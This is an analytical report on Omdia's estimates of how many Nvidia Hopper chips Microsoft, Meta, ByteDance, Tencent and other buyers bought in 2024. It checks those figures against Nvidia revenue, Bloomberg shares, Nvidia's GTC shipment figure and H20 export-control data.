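# Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought about 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024

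## What Omdia estimated and how

In December 2024 the Financial Times published estimates by Omdia, a technology research firm, of how many Nvidia Hopper chips each large customer had bought that year. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000, more than twice as many as any other company. The buyers have never officially published their purchases, so outside researchers rely on Omdia's numbers for lack of better data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses them to work out how much computing power each large technology company owns.

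Nvidia designs most of the chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. It sold the Hopper generation mainly from late 2022 to 2025. The standard Hopper model is the H100, and the H200, which followed in 2024, has more memory. Nvidia also made weaker Hoppers for China to comply with US export controls. It made the H800 until the US government banned its export in October 2023, and then the H20, which reached the market in February 2024 according to Epoch AI's timeline of chip sales. The Hopper count excludes the next generation, Blackwell, which Nvidia had started to ship by the time Omdia's figures appeared.

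### Why the purchases are secret

Nvidia often sells Hopper chips to manufacturers such as Foxconn, Dell or Super Micro, which build them into servers and sell the servers to companies such as Microsoft. Nvidia's annual report therefore separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them (*Segment Information*). For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia disclosed that one direct customer accounted for 12% of revenue and two others for 11% each, but it did not name them. A month before Omdia's figures came out, Fortune (2024) wrote that it was difficult to tell whether such customers were middlemen or end users, and Fortune (2025) reported that the biggest were still anonymous the following August.

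Nvidia knows more than outsiders about where its chips end up, but it too relies partly on estimates. In filings quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia describes its revenue from indirect customers as "an estimation" based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. A company that buys mostly through server makers may be the only one with an exact count of the chips it bought.

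### The estimates

*Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) contains most of Omdia's figures. The trade publication DCD adds a combined figure for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla. The Register put Oracle's 2024 total at 163,000 GPUs, 23% of them from Nvidia's rival AMD. That leaves about 125,500 from Nvidia, and Epoch AI gives Omdia's figure as 125,000.

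| Buyer | Omdia's estimate of Hopper chips bought in 2024 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | Confino |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 | Confino |
| Tencent | about 230,000 | Confino |
| Meta | 224,000 | Confino |
| xAI with Tesla | about 200,000 | DCD |
| Amazon | 196,000 | Confino |
| Google | 169,000 | Confino |
| Oracle | about 125,000 | Epoch AI |

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle are the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, are Chinese companies.

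The eight rows add up to about 1.86 million chips. Omdia's full ranking had twelve buyers, who bought more than two million according to Qian's *Nvidia's AI dominance challenged by AMD and Custom Silicon*. If xAI and Tesla count as one buyer, four buyers are missing from the table, and together they bought at least 140,000 Hoppers. None of these reports names them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is a likely candidate. It disclosed that its stock of GPUs grew from 53,000 to 250,000 during 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that virtually all of the added GPUs were H100s and H200s. Adding those chips would bring the sum to about 2.06 million, which fits the reported total, though Omdia's figure for CoreWeave could well be lower.

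The table counts chips regardless of speed, so an H20 counts as much as an H100. Researchers comparing computing power instead convert to H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing speed as a multiple or fraction of one H100's. Press accounts also differ on which models Omdia counted. Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* lists H100s and H200s for Microsoft, and H800s and H20s for the Chinese companies. Pastor, in *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*, mentions the H100 and the GH200, which joins a Hopper chip to a central processor. The H800's inclusion is odd because its export had been illegal since October 2023, and legal Chinese purchases in 2024 should therefore have been almost entirely H20s.

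Microsoft supplies computing power to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Heise notes that it is unclear how the 485,000 chips are split between Microsoft's own products and OpenAI. Nvidia declined to comment on Omdia's report. A Microsoft spokesperson told Confino about the value of the company's partnerships with chip makers but did not confirm or dispute any figure.

### From spending to chips

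Omdia belongs to the listed company Informa TechTarget and makes its money from market data. Its server tracker covers manufacturers' market shares, investment by type of customer and the adoption of servers with AI chips. Only subscribers can read the full data. The buyer figures are public because Omdia gave them to journalists at the Financial Times and at the compliance news site GRIP, which published *Microsoft has purchased half a million advanced Nvidia chips*.

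According to the Financial Times, Omdia based its estimate on the buyers' disclosed capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment), server shipments, and supply chain intelligence. Pastor describes the last of these as information from sales channels and vendors. Omdia has not published how it calculated the number of chips from these inputs. Its other figures allow a reconstruction, but this may not resemble what its analysts did.

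The hyperscalers report their total capital spending every quarter but not how much of it goes on AI chips, so an analyst must first estimate how much goes on servers. Omdia estimated that Microsoft spent $31 billion on servers in 2024. It put Nvidia's share of spending across the whole server market at 43%, so if Microsoft was typical, it spent about $13.3 billion on Nvidia products. Epoch AI estimates that the average H100 or H200 sold for between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024, with a central value of about $28,200. Dividing Microsoft's Nvidia spending by that central value gives about 473,000 chips, within 3% of Omdia's figure.

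That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the price range alone would allow anything from 417,000 to 533,000 chips. For Amazon, whose server spending Omdia put at $26 billion, the same arithmetic gives 396,000 Hoppers, about twice Omdia's estimate of 196,000. At the central price, 196,000 chips would have cost Amazon $5.5 billion, or 21% of its server spending, compared with 44% for Microsoft. A lower percentage is plausible for Amazon because it designs its own AI chips, but nobody could work out the 21% from Amazon's accounts, so Omdia must have had other evidence about what each company bought.

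Part of the estimate could come from server shipments, because AI servers come in standard configurations. *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, a late 2023 article by Omdia analysts Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis, describes the most popular server for training language models as a machine with eight H100s or A100s (the A100 is Hopper's predecessor). At eight chips each, Microsoft's 485,000 would fill about 60,000 servers. An analyst who knows roughly how many of these servers Foxconn or another manufacturer delivered to Microsoft can multiply by eight to estimate the number of chips without relying on their price.

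This approach could count a server twice, once when Foxconn builds it and again when Dell sells it under its own name. In a press release on the server market from the same week as the chip estimates, Omdia (2024) said that it credits Foxconn and similar manufacturers only with what they sell directly to users. Omdia has not said publicly whether the chip count follows the same rule, but it would need a similar one to avoid double counting.

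"Supply chain intelligence" is the vaguest of the inputs. It presumably includes what server makers tell Omdia in conversation. In the 2023 article, for example, Galabov and colleagues reported that manufacturers had quoted them waits of 36 to 52 weeks for servers with H100s. Such information can be very good or very patchy, and its quality probably differs from buyer to buyer.

Omdia published no error ranges, so readers cannot tell how far the true number might be from 485,000. It also did not publish a cut-off date or how it weighted its inputs where they disagreed. The figures appeared before the end of 2024, so they must either include a forecast for the last weeks of the year or leave those weeks out. Epoch AI, whose own estimate of Nvidia's total sales for the year is much higher, suggests that Omdia's total may have covered only part of the year.

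### The dollar figures

Omdia valued the world's server market at $229 billion in 2024. TelecomTV's *Foxconn set to top 2024 server sales ranking* gives Omdia's 2023 figure as $122.5 billion, so spending rose 87% in a year. Ten buyers accounted for nearly 60% of the 2024 total, or about $137 billion. Nvidia received 43%, or about $98 billion. TweakTown's *Analyst* cites Omdia data in which Nvidia's share of server component costs rose from 15% at the start of 2023 to 44% at the end. "We're close to the peak," Vlad Galabov, who directed Omdia's data centre research, told the Financial Times, according to TechSpot.

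The $98 billion can be checked against Nvidia's revenue, which the company publishes by type of product. In the fiscal year to 26 January 2025, which nearly coincides with calendar 2024, Nvidia reported $102.2 billion from data centre computing products, excluding networking equipment. Omdia's figure is about 4% lower. Another Omdia number also supports the estimate. The Star's *The furious race to unseat Nvidia* (2024) gives $126 billion as Omdia's forecast for 2024 spending on "computers without Nvidia chips". This is probably all server spending that did not go to Nvidia, which would leave $103 billion of the $229 billion for Nvidia. If the $126 billion covered only computers without Nvidia chips, the remaining $103 billion would have to cover the full price of the computers with them. After Nvidia's 43%, less than $5 billion would be left for all the other processors, memory and assembly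 in those computers.

The match between Omdia's total and Nvidia's revenue is only limited evidence for the estimate, because the two numbers are probably not independent. In 2023 Galabov and colleagues inferred from Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue of $14.5 billion that it had shipped nearly half a million H100s and A100s, which implies about $29,000 per chip. If Omdia worked the same way in 2024, its total for Nvidia was bound to come out close to what Nvidia reported. Nvidia's reported revenue doesn't provide a similar check on how Omdia divided that total among buyers, including the 485,000 chips it attributed to Microsoft.

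### The 2023 estimate

Omdia had produced a similar ranking a year earlier, with about 150,000 H100s each for Microsoft and Meta and about 50,000 each for Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent. Much of the press took these for one quarter's sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* compared them with Nvidia's revenue for the third quarter of its fiscal year, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* also reported half a million H100s sold in three months. If the figures were quarterly, Microsoft might have bought as many as 600,000 in a year at the same pace, and Omdia's estimate of 485,000 for 2024 would be a decline.

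The quarterly reading is almost certainly wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) reported from the same Omdia study that Microsoft and Meta would each receive more than 150,000 H100s "by the year's end". Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs* gives the same deadline. Omdia's chart circulated widely that December, and a post from The Verge, preserved as TechYes' *The GPU haves and have-nots* (2023), labels it "H100 GPU shipments this year".

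The confusion seems to come from two totals that happen to be similar. The purchases of the six named buyers add up to 500,000, and Omdia separately estimated that Nvidia had shipped nearly 500,000 chips to all customers in the third quarter. But the quarterly estimate included A100s, and Galabov and colleagues did not break it down by buyer. If both numbers described the same three months, the six companies would have taken Nvidia's entire output, leaving nothing for ByteDance, CoreWeave or the server makers' other clients, and the quarterly total could not have included any A100s.

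The Financial Times's 2024 article also indicates that Omdia's figure of 150,000 for 2023 covered the full year. It reported that Microsoft's Hopper orders in 2024 were more than triple its 2023 total, which must therefore have been below about 162,000. If Microsoft had received 150,000 in a single quarter, it could have bought fewer than 12,000 in the other three, which is unlikely in a year when every large technology company was trying to get H100s. The comparison probably rests on Omdia's data for both years, so it doesn't show whether the 2023 figure was right. The only outside opinion from the time came from chip experts and AI practitioners, who told The Information that the chart looked "directionally accurate". By The Information's account, the chart covered H800s as well as H100s.

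If Omdia's figures cover full years, Microsoft and Meta bought equal numbers of chips in 2023. Microsoft took the lead in 2024, when its purchases more than tripled and Meta's grew by about half.

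## Whether the numbers for American buyers are right

Evidence published since December 2024 mostly supports Omdia's ranking of American buyers, but it suggests that Omdia counted too few chips for each of them.

### The case for the ranking

According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the period up to January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company Alphabet for 5.6%. Omdia ranks the four companies in the same order and also puts Microsoft's purchases at about twice Meta's.

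Epoch AI rescaled Omdia's figures to compare chip counts with revenue shares. It assumed that the five hyperscalers together provided 45% of Nvidia's revenue, and divided that 45% among them in proportion to their chips. Microsoft has 485,000 of the five companies' 1,199,000 chips, or 40.5%, which gives it about 18% of Nvidia's revenue. Meta gets 8.4%, Amazon 7.4%, Google 6.3% and Oracle 4.7%. For the four companies that Bloomberg also covers, these shares are within one percentage point of Bloomberg's estimates.

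Epoch AI chose the 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg, so the match tests only how the chips are divided among the companies and is no evidence that Omdia's total is right. The division can also be tested without that 45%, by comparing each company's share of the chips Omdia attributes to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google with its share of the revenue Bloomberg attributes to those four. Microsoft has 45% of the chips and 46% of the revenue, Meta has 21% and 22%, Amazon has 18% and 18%, and Google has 16% and 14%. The shares are very close for two estimates of secret purchases.

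Both firms may have started from the same disclosed capital spending, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Bloomberg's estimates of each buyer's share have also changed. In August 2024, its analysts put Alphabet at 7% and Amazon at 6%. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, reported by Business Insider, gave Microsoft 15% and Meta 13%. Microsoft came first each time, but its lead over Meta was only two percentage points in the earlier estimate, and the order of Amazon and Alphabet is uncertain.

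Nvidia's filings are also consistent with a single dominant buyer. In its annual report for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia estimates that one indirect customer accounted for 10% or more of its revenue. It doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg's revenue shares would put Microsoft well above 10% and Meta just below. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri had concluded from earlier disclosures that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024. Sources at Nvidia also told The Information that Microsoft was the company's biggest customer in 2024.

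Nvidia's filings leave some room for doubt. In *Nvidia's 10Q filing sets off customer guessing game* (2024), Constellation Research reported that two indirect customers each accounted for at least 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2024, and guessed that they were Microsoft and Meta. One of the unnamed direct customers could also be a large technology company, because Nvidia says some customers buy chips directly and arrange the assembly themselves.

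### The case that the counts are too low

At its GTC conference in March 2025, Nvidia showed a slide with 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers) in 2024. In Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), Huang calls these "hopper shipments" and names the four as Amazon, Azure (Microsoft), GCP (Google) and OCI (Oracle). He says the figure leaves out AI companies, startups and enterprises. Meta, which has no comparable public cloud, is not among the four.

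Omdia's figures for the same four companies add up to 975,000 chips, or 75% of Nvidia's 1.3 million. Rounding can't explain the difference of 325,000, because Omdia would still be 275,000 short if the exact total was 1.25 million. The way Nvidia counts GPUs can't explain it either. The slide counts each Blackwell chip as two GPUs, but a Hopper chip is a single GPU. If Nvidia left out chips that Microsoft and Google bought for their own products rather than their clouds, the true gap is larger.

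Nvidia's number is partly an estimate, but the company had little reason to exaggerate it. Huang used the slide to show how much demand had grown with Blackwell, and a higher Hopper number would have made that growth look smaller.

The higher total also fits Nvidia's revenue better. Nvidia earned $102.2 billion from data centre computing in the fiscal year to January 2025, of which about $11 billion came from Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia said cloud providers accounted for 45% to 50% of its data centre revenue in the last three quarters of that year. At 45%, they would have spent about $41 billion on computing products other than Blackwell. That works out to $42,000 per chip if they bought 975,000 Hoppers, or about $31,600 if they bought 1.3 million. Epoch AI's price range is $25,000 to $32,000, so the first figure is far too high and the second is just within the range.

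This calculation is uncertain because the four companies may have bought more than their share of the Blackwells, and Nvidia may count smaller firms such as CoreWeave as "cloud providers" in some quarters. If the four had bought every Blackwell, the price per chip for 975,000 Hoppers would still be about $36,000. That price falls within Epoch AI's range only if one also subtracts the cost of the roughly 197,000 GPUs that CoreWeave added in 2024.

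Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, by dividing Nvidia's computing revenue among chip models and then by estimated prices. The figure appears to exclude the H20, because subtracting Blackwell and about 13% for the H20 from the revenue leaves $78 billion, enough for nearly 2.8 million chips at Epoch AI's central price of $28,200, or slightly fewer after a deduction for software. The model may overestimate sales slightly, since it gives 4.3 million Hoppers sold outside China by October 2025, whereas Huang said 4 million. Correcting a similar error in 2024 would reduce the 2.7 million to about 2.5 million. Omdia's total is well below Epoch AI's, but the size of the gap is unclear because the press reports cover only Omdia's twelve largest buyers.

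### Who bought the missing chips

If Omdia undercounted all four cloud providers by the same proportion, Microsoft bought about 647,000 Hoppers rather than 485,000. If all the missing chips were Microsoft's, it bought 810,000. But Nvidia's total doesn't prove that Microsoft was the largest buyer, because adding all the missing chips to either Amazon's count (for a total of 521,000) or Google's (494,000) would put that company ahead of Microsoft.

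Microsoft would lose its lead, though, only if Omdia was nearly right about three of the companies and missed more than half of the fourth's chips. Even if Microsoft bought none of the 325,000 missing chips, Amazon would need at least 289,000 of them to overtake it, and Google would need 316,000.

The revenue shares make such an error unlikely and also provide a separate way to estimate the chip counts. Bloomberg's 19% share for Microsoft is $24.8 billion of Nvidia's $130.5 billion total revenue. If Microsoft's spending had the same mix as Nvidia's data centre sales, about $19.6 billion of it went on computing products other than Blackwell. At $28,200 per chip, that would buy about 700,000 Hopper chips. The table applies the same method to the other companies.

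| Buyer | Omdia's count | Omdia's count scaled to Nvidia's 1.3 million | Count implied by Bloomberg's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 647,000 | about 700,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 261,000 | about 275,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 225,000 | about 205,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 167,000 | no estimate |
| Meta | 224,000 | not in Nvidia's total | about 340,000 |

The implied counts for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to about 1.18 million, which fits within Nvidia's 1.3 million and leaves roughly 120,000 for Oracle. The close fit is partly luck, because Epoch AI's price range could move the sum by about 150,000 in either direction. For Microsoft, that price range implies a count between about 610,000 and 785,000. Omdia's 485,000 is well below this and would require an average price of about $40,500.

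Omdia's estimate that Microsoft spent $31 billion on servers, reported by Pastor, is evidence against a much higher number of chips. At the central price, 647,000 Hoppers would have cost $18.2 billion, or 59% of that spending, not including the processors, memory and other parts of the servers. Such a high share is possible in a year when Microsoft was building mainly for AI, but it would leave little for its ordinary cloud business. If Omdia's chip count is too low, its estimate of Microsoft's server spending may be too low as well.

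### Why Omdia might have counted too few

Epoch AI suggests the simplest explanation, that Omdia counted only part of the year. When Confino reported the figures on 19 December 2024, Nvidia's most recent results ran to 27 October. Its quarterly report, also on Equibles, gives $69.6 billion of computing revenue for the nine months to that date. That is 76% of the full-year figure of $91.2 billion without Blackwell, almost the same as the 75% of Nvidia's chip total that Omdia counted.

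That match is suggestive, but Omdia's dollar figures point to a longer period. The $98 billion it attributed to Nvidia is too much for nine months. It is close to Nvidia's computing revenue for the full fiscal year, and closer still to its total data centre revenue for the four quarters to October 2024, which was $18.4 billion in the first of them, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, and $79.6 billion in the other three combined. An analyst writing in early December could have used those four quarters as a stand-in for 2024. But a chip count for the same quarters would be only about 7% too low, judging by computing revenue, because Nvidia was already selling large numbers of Hoppers in late 2023. The cut-off date can therefore explain the whole gap only if Omdia used a shorter period for its chip count than for its dollar figures.

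Chips held by server makers could explain a smaller part of the shortfall. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to a server maker, but Omdia may have counted chips only when the finished servers reached the buyer. This delay would lower Omdia's count for a year only if server makers held more chips at the end of the year than at the start, because the chips held at the start would be counted later that year. If the delay were three months, Omdia would be counting the chips Nvidia sold in the four quarters to October, and the shortfall would again be about 7%.

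The difference between fiscal and calendar years matters even less. Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so if the slide's "2024" meant that year, it included most of January 2025 instead of January 2024. At the average monthly sales of the two quarters, the swap adds only about 2%. The slide can't refer to Nvidia's fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024. Nvidia's entire computing revenue for that year was $39 billion, enough for about 1.3 million Hoppers at Epoch AI's central price for 2023, so the four cloud providers would have had to buy practically everything Nvidia sold.

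Another possibility is that one of the figures refers to orders and the other to deliveries. The Financial Times wrote of Microsoft's orders, whereas Huang spoke of shipments. *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (Cherney, Bajwa and Kachwala, 2025) reported that the Blackwell number next to the Hopper number on Nvidia's slide was for orders. If the 1.3 million also included Hoppers that the cloud providers had ordered but not yet received, fewer than 1.3 million arrived in 2024. Huang's wording and the revenue calculation both suggest that it didn't, since Nvidia doesn't book revenue for undelivered orders.

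A delay at the server makers and an early cut-off could together explain most of the gap. Or Omdia's information from suppliers may have left out some chips.

### Meta

Meta is the only hyperscaler that publicly gave a number for its H100s, but journalists and researchers have read it in two ways. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote on Instagram that Meta was building computing infrastructure "including 350,000 H100s by the end of this year", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters used to train its Llama 3* took the number as new purchases. Epoch AI does too, but writes that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024. If that is right and Meta carried out the plan, Omdia's estimate of 224,000 is about a third too low.

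Meta's own wording suggests that 350,000 was the total number of H100s it expected to own, including those it already had. On the earnings call two weeks later, Zuckerberg said that by the end of the year "we'll have about 350k H100s" (transcript, Meta 2024). In March, an engineering post by Meta (2024) described infrastructure that "will include 350,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs" by the end of 2024. Reuters' *Meta bringing together AI research and product teams* (2024) also reported that Meta planned "to have" that many. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 in 2023, which would leave about 200,000 to buy in 2024. Omdia's 224,000 would then be slightly more than Meta needed.

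This second reading is almost certainly correct, but it tests Omdia's count only weakly because it relies on another Omdia estimate. If Meta received fewer chips in 2023, it had to buy more in 2024. The March post describes two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, or about 49,000 in total. If Meta owned only those at the start of the year, it needed about 300,000 more, though it probably had others.

Meta also never confirmed whether it met the target. Epoch AI thinks Meta may have bought more Hoppers than planned because it received fewer Blackwells. Zuckerberg spoke only of H100s, while Omdia's Hopper count may include H200s. Meta's statements therefore give no particular reason to raise the 224,000, but they don't rule out the 340,000 implied by Bloomberg's revenue share.

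### xAI, Tesla and CoreWeave

Omdia's figure of about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together is harder to test, because Epoch AI's figures for the two companies date from late 2025. Tesla disclosed that it had training capacity equal to 120,000 H100s at the end of September 2025. Unless it had retired or resold chips, it can't have bought many more than 120,000 Hoppers in 2024, so xAI must have bought at least about 80,000 for Omdia to be right. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's two large data centres in Memphis had a capacity of about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is consistent with xAI having bought 80,000 Hoppers in 2024, but also with a much higher or lower number, because it includes chips that xAI installed during 2025.

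CoreWeave would be a much better test, because its disclosures show that it added 197,000 GPUs in 2024, slightly more than Omdia's figure for Amazon. CoreWeave's electricity capacity supports Epoch AI's view that nearly all of these were Hoppers. That capacity grew by 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per added GPU, and Epoch AI calculates from server specifications that an H100 or H200 needs about 1,454 watts.

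The press reports don't include Omdia's figure for CoreWeave, but subscribers to its data may be able to look it up. If Omdia's figure is close to 197,000, the undercount probably doesn't affect every buyer. A figure near 150,000 would suggest that Omdia missed about a quarter of CoreWeave's chips too, which would be consistent with a count that stopped in the autumn. The comparison would need to allow for timing, because CoreWeave counts GPUs when it puts them into operation, which in early 2025 was about three months after it bought them.

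## What the ByteDance and Tencent figures show about China

Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024, more than Meta, Amazon or Google. PC Gamer concluded that Chinese companies had received more Nvidia chips than those three "despite export controls". Most of the chips were probably H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's computing speed. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) instead described them as H100s and H200s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. If that were right, the controls would have barely limited the two companies.

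### Why the headline could be right

Both companies could afford the chips. At Epoch AI's central price of about $12,200, 230,000 H20s cost $2.8 billion. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The purchases were also legal, because the US government allowed H20 exports until April 2025.

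The H20 is also well suited to inference, or running a finished model for users. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from its memory. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, chips wait so long for this data that they typically use only about 10% of their computing speed while generating text, compared with 30% to 50% in training. A chip with a slow processor and fast memory can therefore do this work well. ByteDance has more than a billion users, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, so it needs a lot of inference.

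Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of the new chips outperforms the H100 by more than 20% in inference. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites them for the same claim about the H20. The 2023 article came out before mass production began, so the figure was probably calculated from the chip's specifications, not measured on working servers. It is close to the H20's advantage over the H100 in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

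### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

The October 2023 export rules limit a chip's processing performance, both in total and relative to its size, but not its memory bandwidth. Nvidia therefore slowed the H20's processor and kept its memory fast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* and IFP list the H20's specifications. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast as the H20 by Nvidia's own figures, which implies a 16-bit speed of 989 teraflops (trillion operations per second) for the H100.

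| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a multiple of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing speed | 148 teraflops | 989 teraflops | 0.15 |
| 8-bit computing speed | 296 teraflops | 1,979 teraflops | 0.15 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 1.20 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 1.18 |
| Connection to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.00 |

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, so it counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100. If all of ByteDance's 230,000 chips were H20s, they were equivalent to about 34,400 H100s. Google's 169,000 Hoppers had nearly five times that computing speed.

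The comparison is very different for memory bandwidth. The last column of the next table shows how many H100s would have the same total bandwidth as each company's chips. The American figures are ranges because the H200 computes no faster than the H100 but has more memory bandwidth, at 4.8 TB/s, and the press reports don't break down each company's purchases by model.

| Buyer | Chips, by Omdia's estimate | H100s with the same computing speed | H100s with the same memory bandwidth |
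|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance or Tencent, if all H20s | 230,000 | 34,400 | 271,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 | 224,000 to 316,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 196,000 | 196,000 to 277,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 169,000 | 169,000 to 239,000 |

ByteDance and Tencent each bought more total bandwidth than Google, whatever Google's mix of Hopper models, but more than Meta only if fewer than about half of Meta's Hoppers were H200s. Omdia probably undercounted the American companies' chips, and correcting for that would narrow or reverse these leads.

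Bandwidth overstates the H20's performance in some kinds of inference. Before a model starts to answer, it must process the user's whole prompt, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that computing speed usually limits this stage. An H20 could take nearly seven times as long as an H100 to process a long prompt. Software can also make computing speed matter more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found a way to shrink the stored record of the text by more than 90%, and Somala writes that this makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on computing speed. DeepSeek's models increased Chinese demand for H20s, but this technique reduces the H20's advantage over faster chips.

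Opinions of the H20 therefore vary widely. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* calls it "not very good for much" and the older H800 much more useful. Wccftech reported a single synthetic test in which the H20 was 28% slower than the top H100, a much smaller gap than their computing speeds suggest.

A company can also train models on H20s if it has enough of them. Tencent mentions H20s in the published code for its model Hunyuan-Large, although IFP notes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. Hunyuan-Large's main training reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H20s could do that in about 34 days, and Omdia estimates that Tencent bought more than ten times that many chips.

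### Which Hoppers they bought

Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*, a repost of the Financial Times article, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips, "including the H20 model". It doesn't specify how many were H20s and includes no comment from either company. Other outlets gave conflicting accounts of the chips involved. TechPowerUp, for instance, contradicted both TMTPost and Heise by writing that ByteDance had bought H800s along with H100s from third parties.

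The mix matters because one full-speed Hopper computes as fast as almost seven H20s. If a tenth of ByteDance's chips were full-speed models, its total would rise from 34,400 to about 54,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance would match Google's 169,000 only if about 158,000 of its 230,000 chips were full-speed models.

It is very unlikely that both companies managed this, because together they would have needed about 317,000 full-speed chips. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought only about 116,000 of them before the 2023 ban. Even if all of those counted as 2024 purchases by ByteDance and Tencent, the companies would still have needed about 200,000 more chips from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 for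 all buyers, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Omdia's figures are plausible if nearly all the chips were H20s. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* cites analysts who estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. ByteDance and Tencent would then have bought up to 46% of them, leaving at least 540,000 for Alibaba and other buyers. heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* describes the one million estimate as significantly higher than what Omdia had reported, but the two don't conflict, because Omdia's published figures cover only two Chinese buyers.

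Nvidia's revenue supports the estimate of a million chips. The 13% of computing revenue that Epoch AI attributes to the H20 comes to roughly $13.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. At $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, that would buy 890,000 to 1.33 million chips. This doesn't test how Omdia divided the chips among buyers.

A million H20s amount to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. All the H20s that Nvidia sold to China in 2024 therefore had less combined computing speed than the Hoppers that Omdia attributed to Google alone.

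### Smuggled and rented chips

A count of official purchases leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents arrived this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. For 2024 alone, its median is 159,000, which is slightly more than that year's legal H20s in total computing speed.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. It first collected indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how many chips each sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling,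 but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics provide some separate evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Most of the smuggling cases it lists concern middlemen, so these cases don't show how many of the chips, if any, reached ByteDance or Tencent.

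Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI says US export controls allowed as of early 2026. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that they had access to about one million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. The estimate also includes Tencent projects in Southeast Asia.

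If Oracle owns the chips that ByteDance rents, Omdia presumably credited them to Oracle. ByteDance may therefore use many more full-speed chips than it buys, and some chips in the American totals may serve Chinese customers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. That is a weak reason, since chips in a training run communicate mostly with other chips in the same data centre.

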